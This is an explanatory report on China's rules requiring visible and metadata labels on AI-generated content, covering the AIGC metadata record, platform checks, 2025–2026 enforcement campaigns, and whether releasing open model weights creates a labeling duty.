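# China's AI-generated content labeling rules and how they treat openly released models

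## The rules and whom they bind

China requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An explicit label is a notice that people can plainly see or hear. An implicit label is embedded in the file's data, where software can read it; the mandatory form is a record in the metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. Both requirements originated in the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the 2022 Provisions). They took their present form on 1 September 2025, when the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labeling Measures) and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025 (the national standard), came into force. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content.

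The duties fall mainly on companies whose services generate content for the public or distribute it. Several leading Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, are also available with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the model produces, and run them on their own machines. A company that hosts a model can label each result on its servers before sending it to the user, but whoever runs downloaded weights controls the whole process, including whether it has a labeling step.

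### The problem and the first rules

Regulators worried that people would mistake synthetic content for real. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes several cases from 2024 and early 2025. After an earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, in January 2025, an AI-made picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. Videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views over a holiday in 2024, and some appeared to show him hurling insults. In March 2025 a user named Xu received eight days' detention for spreading an AI-written story about a celebrity's gambling losses. In a question-and-answer text on the Labeling Measures, a CAC official said they were meant to establish which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where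 it came from. The rules require a record in the file as well as a visible notice because the notice shows only that the content is AI-generated.

Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) traces labeling requirements further back, to rules from 2019 and 2021. The 2019 rules required a prominent label on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The 2021 rules required platforms that recommend content by algorithm to add any missing label to synthetic material before passing it on.

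The 2022 Provisions extended this to every common medium. The CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued them in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for generating or editing content with deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, impose two labeling duties that apply under different conditions.

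The implicit label comes from Article 16. A provider must use technical means to mark whatever its users produce or edit, without interfering with their use of it, and must keep logs. It must mark the content whether or not anyone could mistake it for something real.

Article 17 is the source of the explicit label, and it does have a threshold. A conspicuous label is due where a listed service "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The list covers:

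- dialogue and writing services that simulate a person;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identifying features;
- generated faces, face swaps, and manipulated faces or gestures;
- realistic immersive scenes;
- other services that generate or significantly alter information content.

The last item is broad enough to cover almost any generator, so in practice disputes center on the wording about confusion, which, as OCPL points out, nobody has clearly defined. A provider whose service falls outside the list need only offer a labeling function and tell users that they may use it.

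The agencies issued these provisions in the same month that ChatGPT appeared. In July 2023, the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Interim Measures), which took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) reports that an early draft also covered services that were not public-facing, and that the agencies narrowed it after consultation. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images, video and other content in line with the 2022 Provisions. It confirms that the existing duty covers generative AI but creates no new kind of label.

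Neither instrument gave much technical detail on how large a "conspicuous" label should be or what the hidden mark should contain. On 25 August 2023 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a voluntary guideline on labeling methods. Zou and Zhang describe such guidelines as a way for regulators to test what companies will adopt before making anything compulsory. Drafts of the Labeling Measures and of the national standard followed in September 2024.

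### How the layers fit together

The National Radio and Television Administration and the three agencies that issued the 2022 Provisions signed the Labeling Measures on 7 March 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published them a week later as *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and companies had about six months to prepare.

The Labeling Measures add detail to the earlier rules, which remain in force. In the full text, AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), Article 4 specifies where explicit labels go, but only for services already covered by Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions. Article 5 specifies what an implicit label contains, based on Article 16 of the same Provisions. Article 2 limits the Labeling Measures to online service providers that come under the 2021 rules on algorithms, the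 2022 Provisions or the 2023 Interim Measures, so a company outside all three is not a "service provider" under the Labeling Measures.

The Labeling Measures rank below the 2022 Provisions in China's legal hierarchy. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by State Council regulations, then the rules of ministries and similar bodies, and then the "normative documents" in which agencies spell out how to apply the rest. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the 2022 Provisions as a departmental rule. The CAC calls the Labeling Measures a normative document, which cannot create penalties under China's Administrative Penalty Law.

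The technical detail is in a national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued on 28 February 2025. Its "GB" prefix marks it as mandatory. Standards marked "GB/T" are only recommended, though Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) adds that regulators often consult those too when they judge compliance. Article 11 of the Labeling Measures requires service providers to follow mandatory national standards, and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires the same for network products and services in general.

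Practical guides with worked technical solutions rank below the standard. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, describes the structure as "1+1+N", meaning one normative document, one mandatory standard and a growing number of guides.

### Who owes what

**Service providers** have most of the duties. The 2022 Provisions define them as organizations and individuals that provide deep synthesis services, so a lone developer with a public website can be one. The 2023 Interim Measures also include those who offer generation through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. A provider must add both labels, explain its labeling methods in the user agreement (Article 8 of the Labeling Measures) and submit material on labeling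 when it files its algorithm or undergoes a security assessment (Article 12).

Filing figures give an idea of how many businesses this involves. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the CAC (孙, 2026, *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*). Local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions that call an already filed model through an API or similar means.

**Technical supporters** supply the technology behind someone else's service. Under the 2022 Provisions, they must manage their training data, review their algorithms, assess the security of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, and cooperate with inspections. The labeling duties in Articles 16 and 17 apply only to service providers. OCPL describes a chain of obligation that starts with technical supporters, which is accurate for the general duties but not for labeling. A company can hold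 both roles. DeepSeek is a technical supporter when it supplies the model for another firm's product, and a service provider when it runs its own website and API.

**Distribution platforms**, such as the video app Douyin and the microblog Weibo, must check uploads for signs of AI generation and put a notice beside any content that shows them.

When **app stores** review an app, Article 7 requires them to ask the operator whether it offers AI generation and, if so, to verify the material on labeling. They must check documents, but the article doesn't require them to test what the app produces. The 2022 Provisions also require stores to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have since tightened their vetting and rechecked apps already on sale, the CAC said in Xinhua's *China cracks down on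 AI misuse* (2026).

Under Article 10, **users** who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. A person who generates a picture but doesn't publish it has nothing to declare.

The second half of Article 10 binds "any organization or individual", whether or not they offer a service. It forbids them to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The 2022 Provisions already banned the removal of labels by technical means. The Labeling Measures extended the ban to suppliers of removal tools but added the word "maliciously", so it is arguable whether the ban covers someone who removes a label by accident or for a harmless reason.

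### Output without a visible label

Under Article 9, a user may ask the provider for output without an explicit label. A designer who is willing to disclose the use of AI might do this to avoid having a notice printed across the artwork. The provider may agree if the user agreement states the user's own labeling duties and responsibility for use, and if the provider keeps logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

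Article 9's exception covers only the explicit label. The metadata record stays in the file, where a platform can still find it. The exception moves the job of visible labeling from the provider to the user. The CAC's explanation of the article, in Geopolitechs, says the user must declare the content and add an explicit label before releasing it, so in principle the public is still notified. Article 9 does not regulate price, and some providers charge for output without the visible label. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video generator from ByteDance, marks the output of free users and gives paying subscribers unmarked copies.

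### What happens on breach

Article 13 of the Labeling Measures leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, who are to act under other laws and rules. It sets no fines or other sanctions itself. Article 22 of the 2022 Provisions is similar but calls for heavier punishment where the consequences are serious. The sanctions themselves are in the Cybersecurity Law, the related laws on data and personal information, and the 2023 Interim Measures. Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows warnings, public criticism, orders to correct and, for providers that refuse to comply or in serious cases, suspension of the service.

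Enforcement has so far mostly been mild. In November 2025 the CAC issued warnings, ordered corrections and removed apps from app stores over labeling failures, according to *China* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. In April 2026 it acted against three ByteDance products, Dreamina, the video editor CapCut and the character-chat app Catbox. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labeling. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible, though the statement gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters.

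### What 2026 has changed

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, commits the state to support AI research and infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, but it does not require labeling. The amendment also raised fines, as the Library of Congress explained in *China* (2026). An ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties now faces up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, up from 100,000 yuan. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. These maximum fines are for events like a large-scale data leak, and a missing label alone seems unlikely to draw them. The law also covers a wider range of conduct abroad than before, but only where it endangers China's cybersecurity.

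No 2026 rule appears to have amended the Labeling Measures, and Xinhua still described them in September as part of the current framework. Instead, new rules have added duties sector by sector. The CAC had allowed for this in 2025, when it explained that separate labeling requirements for a particular activity take precedence over the general ones.

The CAC started with short video. It issued a labeling policy in May 2026 and by 10 July had confirmed that platforms had acted on failures to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). Since 14 June, uploaders have had to choose from a set of compulsory tags, including one for AI-generated content, and platforms do not publish videos that lack the required label, according to 申 (2026) in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on a state-run news site. Users who conceal this information can lose the video, its reach or their account.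 Short-video uploaders must therefore now make the declaration in Article 10 to publish.

Since 1 September 2026, AI-made micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, have had to display a prominent notice in every episode (香港中通社, *中國9月起施行新規*, 2026). Later that month, an official of the broadcasting regulator said that all broadcast and online programs made with AI must carry a label and that people must review the finished program (李, *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识*, 2026). Rules in force since July require AI companion services to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, a disclosure about the service that is separate from any label on a file.

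Yu's article says labeling guides for AI agents and digital humans are coming, and the CAC has released draft measures on digital humans for comment. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, but Legal 500 noted that no official draft had appeared by mid-2026.

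## What the labels contain and how well they have worked

Besides the explicit label and the metadata record, an AI-generated video can carry a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, such as slight changes to the pixels that only a matching detector picks up. The Labeling Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and the national standard permits them without specifying how they should work.

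### The visible label

A label in words must include "artificial intelligence" or "AI", along with "generated", "synthesized" or both, according to the full translation of the standard in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is enough, but a vaguer phrase such as "created with smart tools" is not. The other requirements depend on the medium.

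| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a superscript "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point between | Clear font and color |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Text height 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point between | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later labels optional | Text height 5% of the frame's shortest side, for 2 seconds |
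| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later labels optional | Text height 5% of the frame's shortest side |

The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, Morse code for "AI". In the article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu Yonghe of the CAC explained that some clips are too short for a spoken notice. He compared the superscript for text to the "TM" beside a trademark. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* (February 2026) describes a video label at both the beginning and end of a clip, but the standard makes the one at the end optional.

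The standard allows a chatbot to show a notice that stays visible beside the content or elsewhere in the interface, such as at the bottom of the page, instead of labeling every answer on the screen. Someone who opens a saved file doesn't see that page, so Article 4 of the Labeling Measures requires an explicit label inside the file whenever a service offers downloading, copying or exporting.

### The record in the file

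The metadata record is an entry named "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. In the Chinese text, 国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), it has seven fields:

- `Label` is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if it is suspected to be.
- `ContentProducer` is the name or code of the service that generated the content.
- `ProduceID` is the unique number that this service assigned to the item.
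- `ReservedCode1` is space for the generating service's own security data.
- `ContentPropagator` is the name or code of the platform that distributes the content.
- `PropagateID` is the platform's unique number for the item.
- `ReservedCode2` is space for the platform's security data.

The two reserved fields are meant to protect the record against tampering. In the standard's example, a provider signs the metadata using a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint, and stores the 40-character result in the first reserved field. If someone later changes the signed data, the fingerprint no longer matches. Using these fields is voluntary. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* summarizes an August 2025 guide that offers reference formats for providers that choose to use them.

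The labels have no dedicated field for the model, the prompt or the user. If a company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers and offers it to the public, it enters its own name as producer, and the label need not mention Alibaba. Tracing a file to a person relies on the item number, which the provider can look up in its logs.

### What a platform checks

When a user uploads something, Article 6 of the Labeling Measures has the platform work through three cases:

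1. The metadata contains a record stating that the content is AI-generated. The platform puts a notice beside the post saying that it is.
2. There is no record, but the user declares the content to be AI-generated. The notice says that it may be.
3. There is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation. The notice says that the platform suspects it.

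In all three cases the platform also adds its own details to the metadata. The three wordings correspond to the values 1, 2 and 3 in the `Label` field. If an uploader declares that they used AI, the platform labels the content only as something that "may be" AI-generated, even though the uploader is best placed to know.

If none of the three cases applies, the post appears without a notice. Sources disagree on whether platforms must actively look for AI content. OCPL says they must, whereas Yu wrote that the system does not make detection mandatory. The text of Article 6 is closer to Yu's reading, since it requires platforms to check the metadata but applies the third case only once a platform has detected signs of AI generation.

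### One video from generator to platform

When a user asks a website for a video, the model's weights determine the pixels of each frame. The serving software, the program that receives the request and runs the model, then draws "AI生成" in a corner of the opening frames, saves the frames as an MP4 file and writes the AIGC record into it.

For a video whose shortest side is 1080 pixels, the label's characters must be at least 5% of that, or 54 pixels, high. The label must stay on screen for at least two seconds, which is 60 frames at 30 frames per second. These minimums allow a fairly modest notice. On a phone held upright, a landscape video is about 7 centimeters wide and 4 centimeters high, so the smallest permitted characters are about 2 millimeters high.

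The weights alone could not write the record, because they are identical in every copy of the model and the record must include the name of whoever runs the service and a new number for each file. Companies can get labeling tools separately from the model. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* documents a function that businesses call to mark videos to comply with the Labeling Measures. *UniMark* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that passes finished videos from Wan 2.1, Alibaba's open-weight video model, to a separate program for watermarking. The toolkit can also overlay a visible mark, but its developers list metadata records as future work. A guide described in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* specifies where to store the record in MP4, MOV and other video formats,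 with examples that use the free media tools ffmpeg and exiftool.

The next table shows the record at each stage of an upload, using invented names and numbers. When the generator first writes the record, it also lists itself as the distributor because no platform is involved yet.

| Field | Before upload | After upload |
|---|---|---|
| `Label` | 1 | 1 |
| `ContentProducer` | GENERATOR-A | GENERATOR-A |
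| `ProduceID` | V0001 | V0001 |
| `ReservedCode1` | Generator's security data, if any | Unchanged |
| `ContentPropagator` | GENERATOR-A | PLATFORM-B |
| `PropagateID` | V0001 | P7788 |
| `ReservedCode2` | Empty | Platform's security data, if any |

The platform reads the 1 in the first field and tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If someone downloads the video and posts it on a second platform, that platform replaces PLATFORM-B with its own name. The standard allows only one record per file, so the first platform's name no longer appears in the record.

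The record can be lost when someone edits or converts the file. If the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform displays the "may be" notice and writes a new record with the value 2. If the uploader doesn't declare it, the platform may still detect the "AI生成" in the corner, in which case it marks the video as suspected AI-generated content and writes a record with the value 3. If the platform misses that too, viewers get no notice. The platform handles a file from a privately run model, which may never have had a record, in the same way. The standard has no rule for what to enter as `ContentProducer` when a platform can't tell who generated the content.

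### Why regulators chose metadata

In his article, Yu acknowledged that the industry regards watermarks as a robust form of implicit label, but he considered them too complex for the many small and medium-sized websites that would have to handle them. The agencies chose metadata as a compromise of moderate difficulty after consultations and pilot tests with large platforms. Listing every platform that had carried a file would make tracing easier, but each platform would have to transmit, store and process more data, so the regulators required a record of only the last one. They left detection optional because platforms differ in their ability to recognize AI content, and relied on users' declarations and any traces the platforms do find.

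The CAC (国家网信办) had given a similar explanation in 2025, in the questions and answers published with its *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知*. An official said that hidden marks in text and watermarks in multimedia files were not made compulsory because they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. This leaves text with the weakest protection, because a paragraph pasted from a chatbot into a post has no file of its own and therefore no metadata. The platform has to rely on a visible label, the user's honesty or its own guess.

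The choice allowed a quick start with nearly everyone taking part, but it means the compulsory hidden label is the one that is easier to lose. Yu listed watermarking, detection and mutual recognition of records between platforms as work still to be done.

### What the counts and field reports show

According to Yu's preliminary figures, after four months major generation services including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen (Qwen) and Wenxin had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied users with more than 1 billion files containing labels. Large platforms including Douyin, Bilibili, Weibo and Xiaohongshu (Rednote) had put notices on more than 220 million items.

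These numbers show that the big companies built labeling systems and put them into use. They don't measure compliance, because nobody knows how much AI content went unlabeled over the same months. The gap between 150 billion labels and 220 million notices doesn't show this either, since most chatbot answers never reach a public platform. The 150 billion figure also comes from the companies' own services, so it doesn't cover what people produced by running DeepSeek or Qwen themselves.

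Yu also cited a survey of internet users one month after the rules took effect. Of the respondents, 76.4% said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, which publishes the practical guides to labeling, ran the survey. Yu gave no sample size, and the reported results don't measure whether people have become better at telling AI content from real content.

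In February 2026 ChinaTalk reported that many AI videos on Chinese social media had no label, including some that showed invented ancient towns or subtly distorted views of real places. One reason was that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular in China, but only Chinese companies have to write the AIGC record, so platforms often had no metadata to check. Another was that no platform wants to be stricter than its rivals. Many clips also mixed real footage with AI effects, such as a real hill under artificial clouds, which makes it harder to decide what should be labeled.

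Zilan Qian of OCPL still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat's video channels in early June, after several enforcement campaigns. Like ChinaTalk's finding, this comes from one person's browsing rather than a systematic sample, and browsing can only identify videos that look artificial. The finding is good evidence that unlabeled videos are easy to find, but it doesn't show what share of the total they make up.

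Platforms also mistake human work for AI output. According to OCPL, Rednote and Weibo users complained that their own writing was flagged as AI when they followed popular templates, and digital artists have started livestreaming their work to prove that they made it. Research that Qian cites helps explain both kinds of error. Commercial detectors recognized 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real pictures that AI had partly altered. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar models. Neither the national standard nor any other rule in force sets a minimum accuracy, so a platform that misses most AI content can still say that it complies.

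Companies also have a commercial incentive to omit the visible label. Dreamina uses unlabeled output as a selling point for its paid tier. By contrast, users of Dramart, ByteDance's service for short AI videos, read an explanation of the rules before getting unlabeled output. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 omits the visible label by default, and OCPL notes that people in China can reach it through a VPN.

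Labels can fail even when they are present and correct. 张立美's Workers' Daily commentary *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (October 2026) described a wave of accounts featuring "Xiaohai", a poor boy who wept on camera about his hard life. Many older viewers bought goods to help him, and some even took a train to visit him. Xiaohai was an AI-generated character, and the accounts carried the notice. According to the commentary, the text was small, and some of its intended readers overlooked it or did not understand what "AI-generated" meant. 张立美 complained that the label had become a kind of pass for deception. That seems a fair description of these accounts, but it is a stronger argument for pursuing fraud than against labeling.

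### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators have responded to the gaps with enforcement campaigns. In February they announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabeled AI content, TechNode (2026) reported. The violations included made-up stories and impersonation, so a missing label was often only part of the offense. The removals equal about 0.4% of one day's video uploads across the Chinese internet, which OCPL puts at more than 130 million.

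A month later, six large platforms mostly added labels. They labeled more than 600,000 videos, removed over 37,000 short videos and suspended more than 3,400 accounts, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). These totals include staged scenes and dramatizations as well as AI content.

The largest campaign began in April, and its first targets included poor labeling, unregistered models, weak content filters and the poisoning of AI training data. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, removed over 6 million items and dealt with more than 26,000 accounts, according to 中央网信办 (2026), the Communist Party office that operates jointly with the CAC. Huawei added a labeling check to its app store review, and the regulator in Jiangsu province opened a channel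 for the public to report missing labels.

On 2 September the CAC announced another 5.61 million removals and action against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, Xinhua reported. These figures appear to cover only the second phase, since two of the three totals are lower than July's. By then the campaign was targeting false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Neither the July nor the September figures count labeling failures separately, so they are little help in judging how often regulators enforce the labeling rules themselves.

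The April action against ByteDance's CapCut, Dreamina and Catbox (Jianying, Jimeng and Maoxiang in Chinese) showed that large companies are not exempt. In describing the CAC statement, however, Jiang mentions only a failure to label effectively and doesn't specify which labels were missing.

On 15 September, 国家网信办 (2026) published ten examples of recent enforcement, including a smaller but much more specific case against a company in Sichuan. The company ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, for AI chat and image generation. It had put no visible label on its output, no record in the metadata and no visible label on exported files, and it had skipped the required security assessment. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. An inspector could have found all three labeling failures in a few minutes by generating a picture, exporting it and reading the file's metadata.

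## Does publishing a model's weights create a duty to label?

A developer that posts a model's weights for download, and does nothing more, probably has no duty to label what other people generate with them. No Chinese authority appears to have ruled on the point, so this is a reading of the texts. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Labeling Measures bind only service providers that already come under the earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.
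2. The 2023 Interim Measures exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.
3. Someone who posts weights offers no generation service and produces no text, image or video that could carry a label.

The exclusion, the part most often cited, covers less than it seems to. Whether publishing a model's weights creates a duty to label depends mainly on whether a download counts as a service.

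### Whom the labeling articles bind

The Labeling Measures create no new class of regulated company. *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes their targets as providers that already have to comply with the three earlier sets of rules. The CAC's own statement, reposted on zgm.cn, similarly presents the Measures as refining the labeling requirements of earlier departmental rules. Whether the Measures cover a developer therefore depends on those earlier rules.

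The 2022 Provisions are the likeliest to catch a developer, because they also bind technical supporters, who supply the technology behind someone else's service. OCPL lists model developers among the liable parties and groups technical supporters with service providers. The text of the Provisions in AGORA is more selective:

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Manage training data; prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice | Service providers and technical supporters |
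| 15 | Review algorithms; assess the security of certain tools | Service providers and technical supporters |
| 16 | Add the implicit label and keep logs | Service providers |
| 17 | Add the explicit label | Service providers |
| 18 | Do not remove or conceal labels | Everyone |
| 19 | File with the regulator, where the service can influence public opinion | Service providers and, by analogy, technical supporters |
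| 21 | Cooperate with inspections and fix security risks | Service providers and technical supporters |

The drafters mentioned technical supporters in Articles 14, 15, 19 and 21 but in neither of the labeling articles, so the omission looks deliberate. Article 15 comes closest to regulating the release of a model. It requires a security assessment from anyone in either role who supplies tools for generating or editing faces and voices, or other material that might affect national security or the public interest. The agencies therefore did consider model suppliers, but required assessments from them rather than labels.

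A publisher of weights may not be a technical supporter at all. The definition covers those who provide technical support for deep synthesis services. A company that licenses its model to a particular app maker clearly fits. A company that posts files for anyone to download fits less clearly, because many of the people who download them will never run a service. The answer makes no difference to labeling, but it could determine whether the publisher has to file or carry out an assessment.

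### What the exclusion covers

The agencies added the exclusion late. The CAC's April 2023 draft applied to those who "research, develop and use" generative AI products to serve the public. A comparison of the two texts by the law firm Han Kun shows that the agencies removed research and development from the final version. They also added the clause on organizations that do not serve the public. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) calls this a significant self-limiting clause. *平衡与发展* (段志超 et al., 2023), by three Han Kun lawyers, interprets the clause as covering both the development of models and companies' internal use of them.

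The clause creates an exception only to the 2023 Interim Measures, and the 2022 deep synthesis Provisions contain nothing like it. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, a 2023 guest post by Sun and Zeng for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the Provisions apply whether a service's customers are individuals, businesses or the public. A company could therefore fall outside the Interim Measures and still have to label content under Articles 16 and 17 of the Provisions.

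The other limit concerns companies with more than one line of business. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) excludes bodies that develop or use the technology "but have not provided generative AI services" to the public. DeepSeek has provided such services since it opened its chatbot. If the test applies to the whole organization, DeepSeek cannot use the exclusion for any of its activities, including its open releases, but if it applies to each activity separately, releasing weights remains outside the Measures. The second interpretation fits better with the opening of the same article, which applies the Measures to the use of the technology to provide services. But under that interpretation a publisher of weights hardly needs the exclusion, because the opening sentence already leaves the publisher out.

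According to Conventus Law's summary, the September 2024 draft of the Labeling Measures exempted enterprises and institutions that develop or apply the technology without serving the public in China. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* describes the exemption similarly. The final text, as reproduced by AGORA, has no such clause.

The deletion does not mean that developers now have to label. Article 2 still covers only service providers under the earlier rules, and the exclusion in the Interim Measures is still in force. The agencies may have dropped the clause because it repeated what Article 2 already implied. They may also have dropped it because it would have exempted some companies, such as a firm that generates videos only for business clients, from duties under the 2022 Provisions. They do not appear to have given a reason. However, a company that serves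 a closed group of customers can no longer point to an express exemption in the Labeling Measures themselves.

### Whether a download is a service

The draft Interim Measures applied to services for "the public" without defining the term. In 2023, Sun and Zeng asked whether this would include an open-source model that anyone could download and install. The final version added an article of definitions but still did not define "the public" or mention downloads. Neither do the 2022 Provisions or the Labeling Measures, so the question is unresolved in all three texts.

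The best argument for treating a download as a service comes from Article 22 of the Interim Measures, which defines providers as those who offer generative AI services, "including" through programmable interfaces "and other means". A regulator could argue that a download is one of these other means. The difference can also seem small to users, since an API and a downloaded model may return the same picture for the same prompt.

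The drafting history, however, suggests that publishing a model's weights does not by itself make someone a provider. In Sun and Zeng's translation, the draft's definition of a provider included those who supply an interface or other means that support others in generating content themselves, which describes publishing a model fairly well. The final definition lacks this wording and requires a provider to offer a generation service, by whatever means.

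The provider's other duties also depend on it running the model. It must sign agreements with registered users, protect the records of what they type, keep the service stable and stop generation when it discovers illegal content. A developer can do none of this for a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The same is true of the labeling duties. The provider must give each item a number and keep a log when it omits the visible label at a user's request, which a publisher of weights cannot do because it never learns that the item exists.

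A developer could train a model to watermark everything it generates, but Article 5 of the Labeling Measures encourages service providers to add watermarks and does not require it. If the publisher also hosts a page where visitors can try the model, it is running a generation service and must label what they generate there, even though it has no such duty for the downloads.

*Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, an article in a Chinese law journal, criticizes the Labeling Measures more generally for giving overlapping duties to different parties and setting inconsistent standards for meeting them. It calls for clear limits on what each party must label. A publisher of weights has good arguments that it has no duty to label, but without an explicit exemption it cannot be certain.

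### DeepSeek's app and API

DeepSeek's duties for the same model depend on how people reach it. It is a technical supporter for the downloadable weights and has no labeling duties for them. As the service provider for its app and website, it must show users that the answers are AI-generated and put both labels in any file it lets them export.

Labeling is harder for the API. The Interim Measures expressly count it as a service, so DeepSeek must label its output too. But the API usually returns a string of text straight to another company's software. The string has no file header to hold a metadata record, and an "AI" notice inside every answer could break a program that expects a bare number or a line of code. DeepSeek also doesn't control the screen on which the customer's users see the result.

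The practical solution is probably for DeepSeek to use Article 9, which lets a provider omit the visible label at the user's request, and for the customer to label what it shows its own users. The customer is also a provider if it offers generation to the public. But the Labeling Measures do not explain how two providers in a chain should divide the labeling work, and the mandatory record has room for only one producer.

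DeepSeek already uses contracts to pass other responsibilities to downstream developers. Its platform agreement makes them legally responsible for handling their end users' data, according to Li and Xu's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Guantao. Sun and Zeng had predicted pressure in the opposite direction, with public-facing companies using contracts to shift risk back to model developers. Neither kind of contract can remove a duty that the rules impose, but either can settle who pays when something goes wrong.

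Nobody appears to have published a side-by-side test of hosted Qwen or DeepSeek and the code released with their weights, so it is unclear what the hosted services add. The CAC told Xinhua in September 2026 that Qwen and other hosted services had stepped up their compliance with the labeling rules, but this was a general statement about the companies' own products. An image model would be simple to test by generating a picture from the same prompt on the official website and on a private machine, then comparing the corners and metadata of the saved images.

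### A company that serves Qwen to customers

If a Chinese company downloads Qwen, runs it on its own servers and offers it to the public, that company must label. Alibaba supplied the weights but does not operate the service. Regulators have likewise acted against operators. The Sichuan company that lost its WeChat mini-program in September 2026 operated the service, and Li and Xu describe a similar case in Chongqing in 2024, when regulators ordered a small studio to shut down a ChatGPT service it had launched without a security assessment.

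The duty to label is less certain for a company with only a few business customers. Those customers may not count as "the public", in which case the Interim Measures do not apply. The 2022 Provisions have no such condition, so the company probably still has to include the metadata record. A visible label is required if the service might confuse or mislead the public, which is more likely for a firm that makes advertising videos than for one that sorts invoices.

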